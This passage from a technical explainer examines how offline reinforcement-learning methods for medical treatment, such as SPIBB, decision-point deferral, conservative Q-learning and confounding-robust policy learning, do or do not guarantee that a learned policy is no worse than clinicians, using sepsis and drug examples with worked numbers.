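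Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, use a sepsis model with 750 states, 25 treatments and a discount factor of 0.99. Score survival as 1 and death as 0, so that V_max is 1, and set δ to 0.05. The logarithm then comes to about 533, and the margin before subtracting G is

ζ = 400 × √(1,067/N) ≈ 13,065/√N

With N at 50, the margin is about 1,850, although the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05, or roughly five more deaths per 100 patients, requires 68 billion examples of each treatment in each state where the policy may depart from clinicians. Reducing it to two more deaths per 100 requires 427 billion.

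Satija and colleagues had 20,954 patients with about 13 decisions each, or about 272,000 decisions in total. With 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, that is about 15 decisions per combination. Even if every decision belonged to the same combination, the margin would be 25. Subtracting G does not fix this, because no policy can really gain more than 1 on this scale.

The formula is looser than it needs to be, for several reasons:

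- Laroche and colleagues suspect that the constant 4 could be 2, which would cut the required N by a factor of four.
- A discount factor of 0.99 allows errors to build up over the equivalent of 100 decisions, while a three-day stay has 18.
- Most of the logarithm comes from 2^S, which allows for patients moving from any state to any other.
- Scoring survival as ½ and death as −½ would halve V_max and barely change the policy's goal.

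Even if a better proof could use all four points to remove 2^S entirely, a margin of five deaths per 100 would still require about 3.5 million examples per combination, or 13 times as many as the whole database contains. At hospital scale, the formal guarantee therefore rules out no policy, not even one under which every patient died.

In theory, SPIBB handles long stays better than importance sampling. Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed for importance sampling grow exponentially with the number of decisions, while SPIBB's margin grows only in proportion to the horizon. With the number of patients that hospitals have, however, importance sampling can be more useful. If clinicians usually agree with a policy, it can give a wide but meaningful bound, such as the 72% above, while SPIBB's theorem gives no meaningful bound.

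### The case that SPIBB works anyway

Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to choose by experiment. They tested SPIBB in a simulated five-by-five grid where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and averaged the scores of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some actions occurred only once or twice and happened to turn out well. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline, except when both N and the dataset were very small, where it sometimes fell slightly below.

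For N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's margin in this grid is about 181. The largest possible loss is 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. This doesn't mean that the algorithm is unsafe, because SPIBB did far better than that margin.

In randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary learning safely improved on a poor baseline, while SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms kept their worst results close to the baseline's performance. Intensive care is probably closer to the second case, since clinicians don't dose at random.

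These experiments support the counting rule as a precaution, but they don't show which N is safe in a hospital. The researchers knew the true value of every policy, so they could see which thresholds failed. A hospital would have to choose N using off-policy estimates, despite their problems. The simulated state also contained everything that affected the outcome, and the algorithm knew the baseline exactly. In the helicopter simulations described earlier, a related algorithm became much less reliable when it had to learn the baseline from a small dataset.

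Later researchers have tried to narrow the gap between theory and practice. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, seek stronger guarantees for the same kind of algorithm. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the problem to reduce the data required. In sepsis, researchers might specify that fluid has the same effect in two neighbouring states, but they would have to justify this medically.

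*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which restricts the policy to actions that are safe according to the data and a list of unsafe states. In the experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case results, particularly when there was little data. A hospital could, for example, list dangerously low blood pressure as an unsafe state. That would protect patients from some recognised dangers, but it would not establish that the policy as a whole is no worse than clinicians.

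### Handing decisions back to clinicians

When SPIBB falls back on the baseline, it uses a model of what clinicians would do. The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) instead hands the decision back to the clinicians. It recommends a treatment only if the records contain at least N examples of it in the patient's current state and patients who received it did at least as well as the average patient in that state. States with at least one such treatment are called decision points. In every other state, the algorithm outputs "defer".

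In the three-dose example, 78.6% of all patients survived. With N at 50, only the medium dose qualifies, because survival on the low dose was slightly below average and too few patients received the high dose. The algorithm therefore recommends the medium dose for everyone. With N at 100, no dose qualifies, and the clinician decides.

Deferring to clinicians works better than copying them when they know something the record leaves out. In the earlier example of a drug that helps severe patients and harms mild ones, a perfect copy causes extra deaths. Deferring avoids those deaths because the clinician can see how severe the illness is.

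But this protection does not apply at a decision point. In the same example, withholding the drug looks better than average, so with enough patients the algorithm would recommend withholding it from everyone, and more of them would die. A larger N makes this error more certain because it reduces statistical noise but not bias.

The method also handles sparse data later in the stay differently. A common treatment may lead to good outcomes through many different states, each of them rare. An algorithm that penalises rare states will avoid such a treatment, even though the records contain plenty of evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues skip the rare states and use the patients' recorded results up to the next decision point.

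This simplifies the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

ζ = (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √[(1/N) × ln(C/δ)]

where C is the number of state–treatment pairs with at least N examples. The total numbers of states and treatments no longer appear. The table compares the examples needed per pair under the two theorems, using the sepsis settings above and assuming that 1,000 pairs qualify as decision points.

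| Largest loss allowed, per 100 patients | SPIBB | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 17 billion | 10 million |
| 5 deaths | 68 billion | 40 million |
| 2 deaths | 427 billion | 248 million |

The newer theorem requires about 1,700 times less data. But to guarantee a margin of five deaths per 100, it still requires about 145 times as many examples of each pair as there are decisions in the whole sepsis database.

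Sharma and colleagues also tested a version for continuous measurements, using data from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It groups patients with similar measurements and plans only one decision ahead. With N at 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method they tested with a higher estimated value than clinicians. It makes so few recommendations that a physician could review them quickly, which may be more useful in practice than the theorem. The estimated value still comes from off-policy evaluation.

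### Discouraging unfamiliar treatments

Many medical studies use methods that steer a policy towards familiar treatments but don't compare it directly with clinicians. Some of these methods restrict the policy itself, while others lower the estimated values of treatments that are poorly represented in the data, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. Conservative Q-learning, introduced in 2020, is a widely used method of the second kind.

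Conservative Q-learning subtracts a penalty when it estimates a treatment's value. In a simple version for the three-dose state, the penalty compares clinicians' choices with an even split among the doses:

penalty = α × (⅓ ÷ clinicians' probability of the dose − 1)

The multiplier of α is about 50 for the high dose, 1.6 for the medium dose and −0.6 for the low dose, which therefore gets a small bonus. With α at 0.001, the high dose still has the highest value, at 0.95. With α at 0.01, its value drops to 0.50 and the medium dose ranks first. With α at 0.02, the low dose ranks first. Data from the same 463 patients can therefore support any of the three recommendations, depending on the α that the researcher chooses.

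Sharma and colleagues argue that sometimes no penalty strength works well. In their example, eight of ten possible actions are dangerous, one is best, and one is mediocre but common. A strong penalty leads to the mediocre action, and a weak one allows the dangerous ones.

Like SPIBB, conservative Q-learning has a safe-improvement bound, which appears in the original work on the method. But using the penalty in a hospital study doesn't establish that the bound is small enough to be useful. The penalty also didn't prevent harm in the diabetes simulations with four-hour windows described earlier.

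*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness, which is that a sequence of individually familiar treatments can still bring patients into conditions that the records hardly cover. Its method, OGSRL, therefore restricts states as well as treatments. A classifier called a guardian learns which combinations of patient state and dose resemble the records. The policy has to keep the expected number of departures from these combinations below a limit, and also has to respect limits on low oxygen levels and low urine output.

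OGSRL's three main theorems concern how well the guardian identifies familiar combinations, how accurate the model's value estimates are, and how close the policy comes to the best one that satisfies the constraints. None directly guarantees that patients do at least as well as they would under clinicians. If the clinicians' own policy met all the constraints, the third theorem would imply such a guarantee up to the error terms, but only for the study's reward, the inverse of the SOFA organ-failure score.

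Those error terms are also large. One of them shrinks as N × h^28 grows, where N is the amount of data and h controls how similar two patients must be to count as neighbours. The exponent is 28 because the model uses 13 variables for the current state, 13 for the next state and two for the doses. With h at 0.5, N × h^28 is only about 0.001 for 340,000 decisions, the equivalent of a thousandth of one observation.

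### Results on hospital records

Satija and colleagues used their sepsis model to test a version of SPIBB with two goals, each with its own reward. The first reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The second subtracted 10 points each time the policy chose a treatment that occurred fewer than 10 times in that state in the training data. The algorithm had to do at least as well as clinicians on both goals, and the user could choose how much weight to give each. The table shows doubly robust estimates averaged over ten random splits of the patients.

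| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, no safety limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, with limits | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no safety limits | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, with limits | 86.8 | 2.5 |

If we ignore discounting, the clinicians' score corresponds to about 82% survival, and the unrestricted survival policy's score corresponds to about 99%. Better dosing is very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, which is a reason to doubt the estimates. The apparent gain almost disappears with the safety limits.

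With equal weights, the limited policy also has an implausibly large gain, to about 93% survival. The SPIBB limit seems to have had no effect, because the results are identical to those of a policy without it that only had to match clinicians on both goals according to the fitted model. Satija and colleagues chose the limit's strictness, ε, using a separate set of patients. Their theorem gives a margin of ε × V_max/(1 − γ), so even the smallest ε in their simulations, 0.01, would allow a loss of 100 points in the sepsis model. A margin of 4 points, or about two deaths per 100, would require an ε of 0.0004. The policy could then move fewer than one patient in 1,000 from one dose to another, even if both doses had 10,000 examples.

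Satija and colleagues also built an accept-or-refuse version based on Thomas and colleagues' method. When survival was the only goal, it scored 65.95 with no variation between runs. They report the same score elsewhere for clinicians on a test set, so the algorithm seems to have left care unchanged.

The policies' recommendations are more informative than their scores. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 722 of the 750 states. The unrestricted survival policy recommended one in 562 of those states, often at a high dose, while the limited policy with equal weights recommended one in 93. The two policies also had different goals, so the SPIBB limit doesn't explain the whole difference, but penalising rare treatments clearly made the recommendations less aggressive. Satija and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the policies are ready for intensive care.

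Yan and colleagues report a much larger benefit for OGSRL, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC and let the policy choose exact doses of fluid and vasopressor. Estimated mortality fell from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%, a 78% reduction, and the average reward rose by 51%.

The mortality estimate comes from a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records. The policy was also trained in a simulator of this kind, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors and scored well because of them. As with the sepsis policies above, the claim that adjusting two treatments would prevent almost four in five deaths isn't plausible without evidence from real patients.

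There is better evidence that the guardian keeps policies close to the records. The same algorithm almost never agreed with clinicians' doses without the guardian, but agreed 55% of the time with it. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement from 79% to 91%, although estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%. A method can stay close to past practice or improve survival without doing both.

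Lee and colleagues claim less for PROP-RL, the method in their diuretic study. It is a sequence of steps for developing a policy, with no theorem about the clinician baseline. It avoids treatments that clinicians rarely chose and penalises uncertain estimates. It also defers to clinicians where the choice seems to matter little, whereas Sharma and colleagues' method defers where the records don't support a change.

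Lee and colleagues used data from 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. They divided the development data in ten different ways and tried many definitions of a patient's state, because a policy can depend heavily on both choices. With only one division and one definition, the worst policy they obtained had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, compared with 6.2% for the clinicians. The policy from the full procedure had an estimated mortality slightly below the clinicians'. The precautions therefore seem worthwhile, though they are not a guarantee.

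The two states where the final policy overrules most clinicians deserve the closest attention. Clinicians gave a diuretic on about a third of patients' days in these states, while the policy always gives one. The patients were older than average, with signs of excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. Lee and colleagues suggest that the kidney problems may explain why clinicians often withheld the drug. If clinicians withheld it from the patients who looked most fragile, and the record doesn't fully capture that judgement, the untreated patients were already more likely to die, so the drug looks more effective than it is.

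## Confounders missing from the record

The earlier example of copying clinicians involved a drug for a condition whose severity the clinicians could see but the record omitted. Suppose the drug lowers the death rate by five percentage points in both severe and mild cases. Of 1,000 patients who look the same in the records, half have severe cases.

| | Severe (500) | Mild (500) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
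| Deaths without the drug | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Deaths with the drug | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Share whom clinicians treat | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Deaths under clinicians | 45.5% | 9.5% | 27.5% |

Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 450 were severe cases, and 205 (41%) died. Of the 500 who did not, 50 were severe cases, and 70 (14%) died. To an analyst who has only the records, never giving the drug appears to cut the death rate from 27.5% under the clinicians' decisions to 14%, but it would actually raise the rate to 30%. Giving everyone the drug appears to raise the rate to 41%, but it would lower it to 25%.

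Importance sampling, FQE and doubly robust estimators would all put deaths under "never treat" at 14%. Overlap is not a problem, because the records contain 500 examples of each choice. More data would not help, because it would only narrow the 95% confidence interval around the same 14%, from about 11–17% with 1,000 patients to 13.9–14.1% with a million. Copying clinicians would be harmless here because the drug helps both groups equally, so the danger comes from a policy that departs from what they did.

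### A limit on what clinicians knew

An analyst who cannot rule out such a confounder can assume a limit on its strength. The usual way to do this is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It uses the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of receiving a treatment divided by the probability of not receiving it. The sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma) limits how far the confounder can shift these odds:

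1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the confounder) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means there is no unmeasured confounding. In the example, half of the patients received the drug, so the recorded odds of receiving it are 1. The actual odds were 0.9/0.1 = 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 9.

The analyst doesn't know this, but can calculate the worst result of "never treat" for any assumed Γ. Each untreated patient in the records stands for themselves and for some of the treated patients, whose outcomes without the drug nobody saw. If there is no confounding, each stands for one treated patient. Otherwise the number can be anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ. In the worst case, the untreated patients who died stand for Γ treated patients each, and the survivors stand for 1/Γ each. The weights are then 1 + Γ and 1 + 1/Γ. The first is Γ times the second, so the upper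 bound on deaths is

0.14Γ / (0.14Γ + 0.86)

| Assumed Γ | Upper bound on deaths under "never treat" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 59% |

The bound passes the clinicians' 27.5% when Γ is about 2.3. For any larger Γ, a cautious method keeps the clinicians' policy. An analyst who assumed a Γ of 2 would adopt "never treat", expecting it to save at least 2.9 lives per 100 patients, but 2.5 more patients per 100 would die.

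This bound is wider than it needs to be. At a Γ of 2.3, the worst-case weights for the untreated patients add up to only about 850, although these patients have to represent all 1,000. Weights that add up correctly give an upper bound of 0.07(1 + Γ) for values of Γ up to about 6, which passes 27.5% at a Γ of 2.9 instead of 2.3. Statisticians call a bound sharp if some scenario consistent with both the data and the assumed Γ reaches it. According to *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), earlier methods for learning policies under such uncertainty did not use sharp bounds. Sharper bounds let a hospital adopt more good policies, but they also remove some accidental protection. For example, a hospital that assumes a Γ of 2.5 would reject "never treat" using the looser bound but accept it using the sharp one.

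Caution can also rule out a beneficial policy. Giving everyone the drug would save 2.5 lives per 100, but the upper bound on deaths under that policy is at least 41% whatever the assumed Γ, so a method that guards against the worst case would never recommend it.

### Learning a policy against the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm for a single decision. It minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the average loss under the new policy minus the average loss under a baseline. If deaths are the loss, a regret of 0.02 means two more deaths per 100 patients. The algorithm works as follows:

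1. Estimate from the records how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they received, and take the inverse, W.
2. Choose Γ, and let each patient's true weight lie anywhere between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).
3. For a candidate policy, find the weights in these ranges that make it compare worst with the baseline.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce this worst-case regret, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

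Step 3 sets a separate weight for every patient, but Kallus and Zhou prove that the algorithm only has to find one cut-off for each treatment. When patients are sorted by how much they add to the regret, those below the cut-off get their lowest possible weight and the rest get their highest.

The baseline must be a fixed rule that uses recorded facts, such as a guideline or "treat no one". Clinicians' decisions don't qualify if they depend on something unrecorded, but a copy of them that uses only recorded facts does. In the drug example, the copy treats half of the patients at random. With Γ at 1.5, "never treat" appears to save at least 6 lives per 100 compared with the copy. With Γ at 3, it might cause 7 more deaths per 100. The algorithm would start rejecting the policy at a Γ of about 2.1. This threshold is lower than 2.3 because the copy's results are also uncertain, whereas the clinicians'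 death rate is recorded.

For two treatments, the main theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true regret ≤ worst-case estimated regret + ((BK + 3)/ν) × √(2 ln(20/δ) / n)

Here B is the largest possible outcome score, ν is the smallest true probability of receiving either treatment, n is the number of patients, and K depends on how complicated the policies may be. The baseline has zero regret against itself. If it is among the candidates, the lowest worst-case regret can't be above zero, so the learned policy does no harm beyond the last term. A clearly negative worst-case regret is evidence that the learned policy improves on the baseline.

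The theorem requires the true weights to lie within the assumed ranges, so it guarantees nothing if Γ is too small. Kallus and Zhou define the true odds using the patient's outcome under the treatment, not the confounder itself. Because severity predicts outcomes imperfectly, a Γ of about 4.6 would be enough in the drug example under their definition, but that is still twice the value at which the method starts to protect patients. Estimating the treatment probabilities adds another error term.

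The last term is also large for hospital-sized datasets. Suppose survival is scored as 0 and death as 1, and every patient had at least a 10% chance of each treatment. With 20,000 patients and δ at 0.05, the term is at least 0.73, or 73 deaths per 100 patients, even if K is zero. Reducing it to two deaths per 100 would take at least 27 million patients. As with SPIBB, the theorem mainly gives a reason to expect the method to work with enough data, and evidence that it works with less has to come from experiments.

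### Tests with a known answer

Kallus and Zhou first simulated 200 patients at a time, with a hidden factor that indicated whether treatment would help each patient and shifted the treatment odds by a factor of 1.5. They compared their robust algorithm with two standard methods that assume no unmeasured confounding. One used inverse weights, and the other used causal forests, which estimate how the treatment effect varies between patients. Over 50 repetitions, the standard methods did worse than the robust algorithm. The result is encouraging, but the hidden factor had exactly the form the sensitivity model assumes.

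The second test used the Women's Health Initiative, an American programme that ran a parallel observational study and randomised trial of hormone therapy after menopause. In the observational study, the therapy appeared to reduce coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the trial, researchers stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease had become dangerously common. One explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better, which protected their hearts.

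Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial, which assigned treatment at random. Their outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treated women, which represented the therapy's other benefits. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

With a bonus of 0.93, both standard methods produced policies that did worse than treating no one, while the robust policy, which tended to treat younger women, did better for some values of Γ. When the bonus was so small that treatment was nearly always harmful, the robust method avoided the harm, but there was no benefit to gain. It treated too few women when the bonus was large enough that nearly everyone benefited, and did worse than a standard method.

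Learning a policy from confounded records and checking it in a trial is a much stronger test than comparing estimates from the same records. But the researchers created the benefit themselves, and the outcome was blood pressure rather than heart disease. The robust policy also beat the baseline only at moderate values of Γ, and a hospital without a trial could not have checked which values worked.

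Assuming that every patient's weight takes its worst value at once may be too pessimistic. Kallus and Zhou therefore offer a version that also limits the average change in weights, for cases where hidden factors affected only some unusual patients. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive direct formulas for a policy's worst-case value and worst-case improvement, so an algorithm no longer has to search for the worst weights. All of this work deals with a single decision, but a sepsis policy makes a new one every few hours.

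### Confounding at every decision

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how quickly small biases build up. Half of patients have a hidden trait and survive whether or not they are treated, and the other half die either way, so the treatment has no effect. At each decision, clinicians treat patients with the trait about 55% of the time and the others about 45% of the time. After one decision, 55% of treated patients survive, although only 50% would if everyone were treated. After 18 decisions, about 97% of patients treated every time survive, compared with 3% of those never treated.

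Namkoong and colleagues define Γ differently, following the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Their Γ compares the treatment odds of two patients with the same record but different hidden traits, and it equals 1.5 here. In the drug example, Γ would be 81 by this definition, so values from the two models aren't directly comparable. At a Γ of 1.5, any valid bounds for this 18-decision policy have to allow for a true survival rate of 50% when the records show 97%.

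Namkoong and colleagues keep the bounds narrow enough to use by assuming that the confounder affected only one decision and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics in sepsis. An undiagnosed heart condition might delay the sepsis diagnosis, and so the antibiotics, while also making death more likely. They assume that after the first dose, a trained team follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

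Even with this assumption, the simplest bound is too wide. It weights every good outcome by 1/Γ and every bad one by Γ, as if all patients with good outcomes were overrepresented as much as possible. The researchers' bound uses the fact that the weights must average to one. It fits a regression in which outcomes worse than the prediction count Γ times as much as better ones, which pulls the prediction down towards the worst case.

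Both bounds were tested in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, comparing policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was better, but hidden confounding exaggerated the benefit. With a true Γ of 5, the new bounds supported antibiotics up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, and the simple bounds only up to 1.75. The assumed Γ at which the evidence stops supporting a conclusion is called the design sensitivity.

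In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary off-policy evaluation picked the worse of two policies when the true Γ was 2. The new bounds showed that confounding alone could explain that policy's apparent advantage, though they did not identify the better policy.

The assumption that unrecorded confounders affect only one decision is reasonable for starting antibiotics but hard to defend for vasopressors and fluids. A clinician who sees mottled skin may raise the dose, check again two hours later and raise it further. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method. They also found that beyond about ten decisions, too few patients matched the policy for reliable estimates.

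### Confounders that fade and confounders that last

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) allows confounding at every decision but assumes that, given the patient's current recorded state, the hidden confounder does not depend on anything earlier. Brief distress that nobody wrote down could fit this assumption. Frailty would fit only if the recorded measurements captured it well, and poverty probably would not fit at all.

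With this assumption, the worst case for each decision can be worked out separately. The method changes one step of fitted Q-learning. Where the standard version averages the future outcomes of similar patients who received the same treatment, the robust version uses

α × (average of all outcomes) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes)

with α = p + (1 − p)/Γ, where p is the recorded probability of the treatment. In the drug example with Γ at 2, α is 0.75, and the second average covers the worst third of untreated patients, of whom 42% died. The estimate is 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 42% = 21%, which equals the sharp bound above.

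The bounds still widen with every decision. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, in a simplified model, they widen at most in proportion to the number of decisions if disturbances to the patient's condition die away, but can widen exponentially if the disturbances grow. A patient in worsening shock may be closer to the second case.

Their assumption can be partly tested. A lasting confounder would normally make a patient's earlier history useful for predicting what happens next, even when the current state is known. In sepsis records from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database, adding the previous state improved predictions at 13 of 17 time steps, and adding the one before that improved them at 8 of 16. Going back further made no detectable difference, so the researchers included two earlier states. The test can't detect a lasting confounder whose effects cancel out or are too weak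 to show up in the data.

As Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised Γ, the recommended treatments moved from fluids towards vasopressors. They note that some clinical literature also favours less fluid, but say that the study is not a medical analysis. The result still shows that a policy's recommendations can depend on a number the researcher has to assume.

In their simulation of a persistent confounder, ordinary fitted Q-learning scored −2.34. The robust version did better, scoring between −2.01 and −1.57 depending on Γ and whether the state included past measurements. But the simulation's reward rules imply that the simulated clinician, who could see the confounder, scored about −1.1. Every learned policy was therefore worse than the clinician, even when the assumed Γ was well above the true one. One reason is that the confounder was not memoryless. Another is that the algorithm looks for the policy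 with the best worst-case value, which need not be better than the baseline, while Kallus and Zhou's algorithm compares the learned policy with the baseline directly.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, drop Γ. They assume that a hidden factor affects only one treatment and the next recorded state, and they let its effect be as strong as the data permit. For a single decision, this means assuming nothing about how the treated patients would have done without treatment. In the drug example, the death rate under "never treat" could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. For a single decision, such a range always includes the clinicians' own result, so it can never show that a different policy is safe.

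Over many decisions, the range can cover almost every possibility. With 18 decisions, if clinicians choose the policy's treatment 80% of the time and the patient could die in any interval, the lower bound on survival is below 2%. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that their bounds are sharp for any number of decisions, so narrowing them would require further assumptions, such as medical limits on which states can follow which. They also assume the distribution of the data is known, so a hospital would have to account for statistical error.

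*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) takes the opposite approach, letting confounders persist from one period to the next but limiting their strength in each period. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers a hidden trait that stays fixed throughout, such as a patient's genetic makeup. However, it estimates what would have happened to a patient whose course is already on record, rather than how a policy would do among new patients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also addresses the problem that the patients in the records may differ from those the policy would treat. A policy learned from Boston records and used elsewhere would face both problems.

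### Evidence about the missing confounder

The E-value is a simpler way to describe how strong a confounder would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the smallest risk ratio that would let a hidden confounder account for the whole observed association, if the confounder were linked that strongly to both the treatment and the outcome. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

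E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst takes its inverse first. The formula comes from the largest distortion a confounder can cause. A confounder with risk ratios of a with treatment and b with the outcome can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the shared value of a and b at which this maximum equals RR.

In the drug example, the risk ratio is 41/14 = 2.93 and the E-value is 5.3. Severe illness was nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplied the risk of death by 5 without the drug and by 9 with it, enough to make a helpful drug look harmful. An E-value of 5.3 might have reassured a reader who couldn't think of so strong a confounder.

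*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, naming possible confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of known risk factors. In the example, the 95% confidence limit closest to no effect is 2.3, which gives an E-value of 4.0. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of an odds ratio before using the formula if at least 15% of patients have the outcome, such as death. Without this step, the odds ratio in the example would give an E-value of 8.0.

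An E-value describes one association between a treatment and an outcome. The E-value for one drug can't establish that a policy is safe, because a policy makes many decisions and its overall results must be no worse than the clinicians'. An E-value also doesn't indicate whether there is a confounder strong enough to explain the association away.

A negative control can provide evidence of a confounder missing from the record. It is an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, or a treatment that could not have affected the outcome, but that the suspected confounder would influence in the same way. Suppose a scan taken just before the drug decision showed organ damage in 60% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and the researchers had left it out of the patient's state. If 90% of the treated patients and 10% of the untreated ones were severe, the scan would show damage in 55%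 of the treated patients and 15% of the untreated ones. The drug cannot have caused damage that preceded it, so the difference must come from confounding. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against confounding, because the scan might miss whatever the clinicians were reacting to.

Proximal methods go further and use such measurements to correct the bias. They need two kinds of proxy for the confounder, one linked to the treatment and one to the outcome. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) applies these methods to sequences of yes-or-no treatments with hidden confounders that change over time. Proximal methods give a single estimate instead of a range, but the analyst has to assume that the proxies carry enough information about the confounder. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that nobody can verify this assumption, and that the estimation is statistically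 difficult.

An instrumental variable is something that changes which treatment patients receive, has no connection with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the clinicians in the example work by day, and the night staff, who see the same mix of patients, give the drug to 70% of severe patients instead of 90%. At night, the share of all patients treated falls from 50% to 40%, and the death rate rises from 27.5% to 28%. Dividing the half-point rise in deaths by the ten-point fall in treatment gives the drug's true benefit of five points, even though nobody recorded severity. Reliably detecting such a small difference in deaths would take about 126,000 patients on each shift. The estimate would also be wrong if night patients did worse for other reasons, such as fewer nurses.

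*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) derives bounds that use both an instrument and Γ, and obtains narrower confidence sets in numerical experiments. Combining the two can also show that an assumed Γ is too small. In the example, 14% of the day shift's untreated patients die, compared with 20% of the night shift's. Both shifts see the same kinds of patient, so their death rates would be the same if no one received the drug. The observed rates are compatible with this only if Γ is at least about 1.5.

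A randomised trial gives a stronger check. If 30% of patients in a trial died without the drug, the sharp bound from the records would have to reach 30%, so Γ would have to be at least 3.3. An analyst who had chosen 2 would know it was too low. But a trial of one drug tests confounding only for that drug, while a sepsis policy chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

### Can anyone justify a value of Γ?

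Trials, instruments and negative controls can show that Γ is too small, but not that it is large enough. The most common argument for an upper limit compares the hidden confounder with recorded ones. Researchers remove each recorded variable in turn, measure how far the treatment odds shift, and argue that no missing variable is likely to matter more than the strongest recorded one.

Estimates of Γ vary widely. In the hormone study, Kallus and Zhou found that removing any variable other than strong predictors such as age changed the odds by a factor of at most about 1.2. In the MIMIC sepsis records, Bruns-Smith and Zhou obtained 1.42 from the 90th percentile of the shifts and 2.48 from the 99th. With either value, "never treat" would have passed under the sharp bound in the drug example. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) studied fluids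 and vasopressors in more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and deliberately hid recorded variables from the algorithm. It reports a Γ of 3.4 for a patient's orthopaedic diagnosis, which it counts among the less important factors.

This method probably gives values that are too low. Recorded variables overlap, so removing one changes little if the others carry the same information. A percentile ignores the largest shifts, but the sensitivity model requires Γ to hold for every patient. A clinician's impression of how sick someone looks may combine dozens of signs, which would make it stronger than any single measurement. In the MIMIC study, the variables were also outputs of an earlier processing step and had no direct clinical meaning, so a doctor could not have judged whether a hidden factor might matter more than one of them.

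Kallus and Zhou suggest learning a policy for each of several values of Γ, rather than choosing one, and plotting each policy's worst-case regret against the confounding that might really exist. In the hormone study, a policy learned with Γ at 1.05 could do harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One learned with Γ at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was weaker. For an already proposed policy, researchers can report the Γ at which it might become worse than the baseline, which is 2.3 or 2.9 in the drug example, depending on the bound. Clinicians then have to judge whether what they know but don't record could double or triple the odds of treatment.

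A hospital could also measure Γ by asking clinicians to record how severe they think the illness is before each decision, for a sample of a few hundred patients. In the example, this would show that clinicians treat nine in ten of the patients they consider severe and one in ten of the others, which puts Γ near 9. If the hospital then recorded severity for every patient, severity would no longer be an unmeasured confounder. Uncertainty would remain about anything else clinicians respond to without noticing it or writing it down.

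## The AI Clinician for sepsis and its critics

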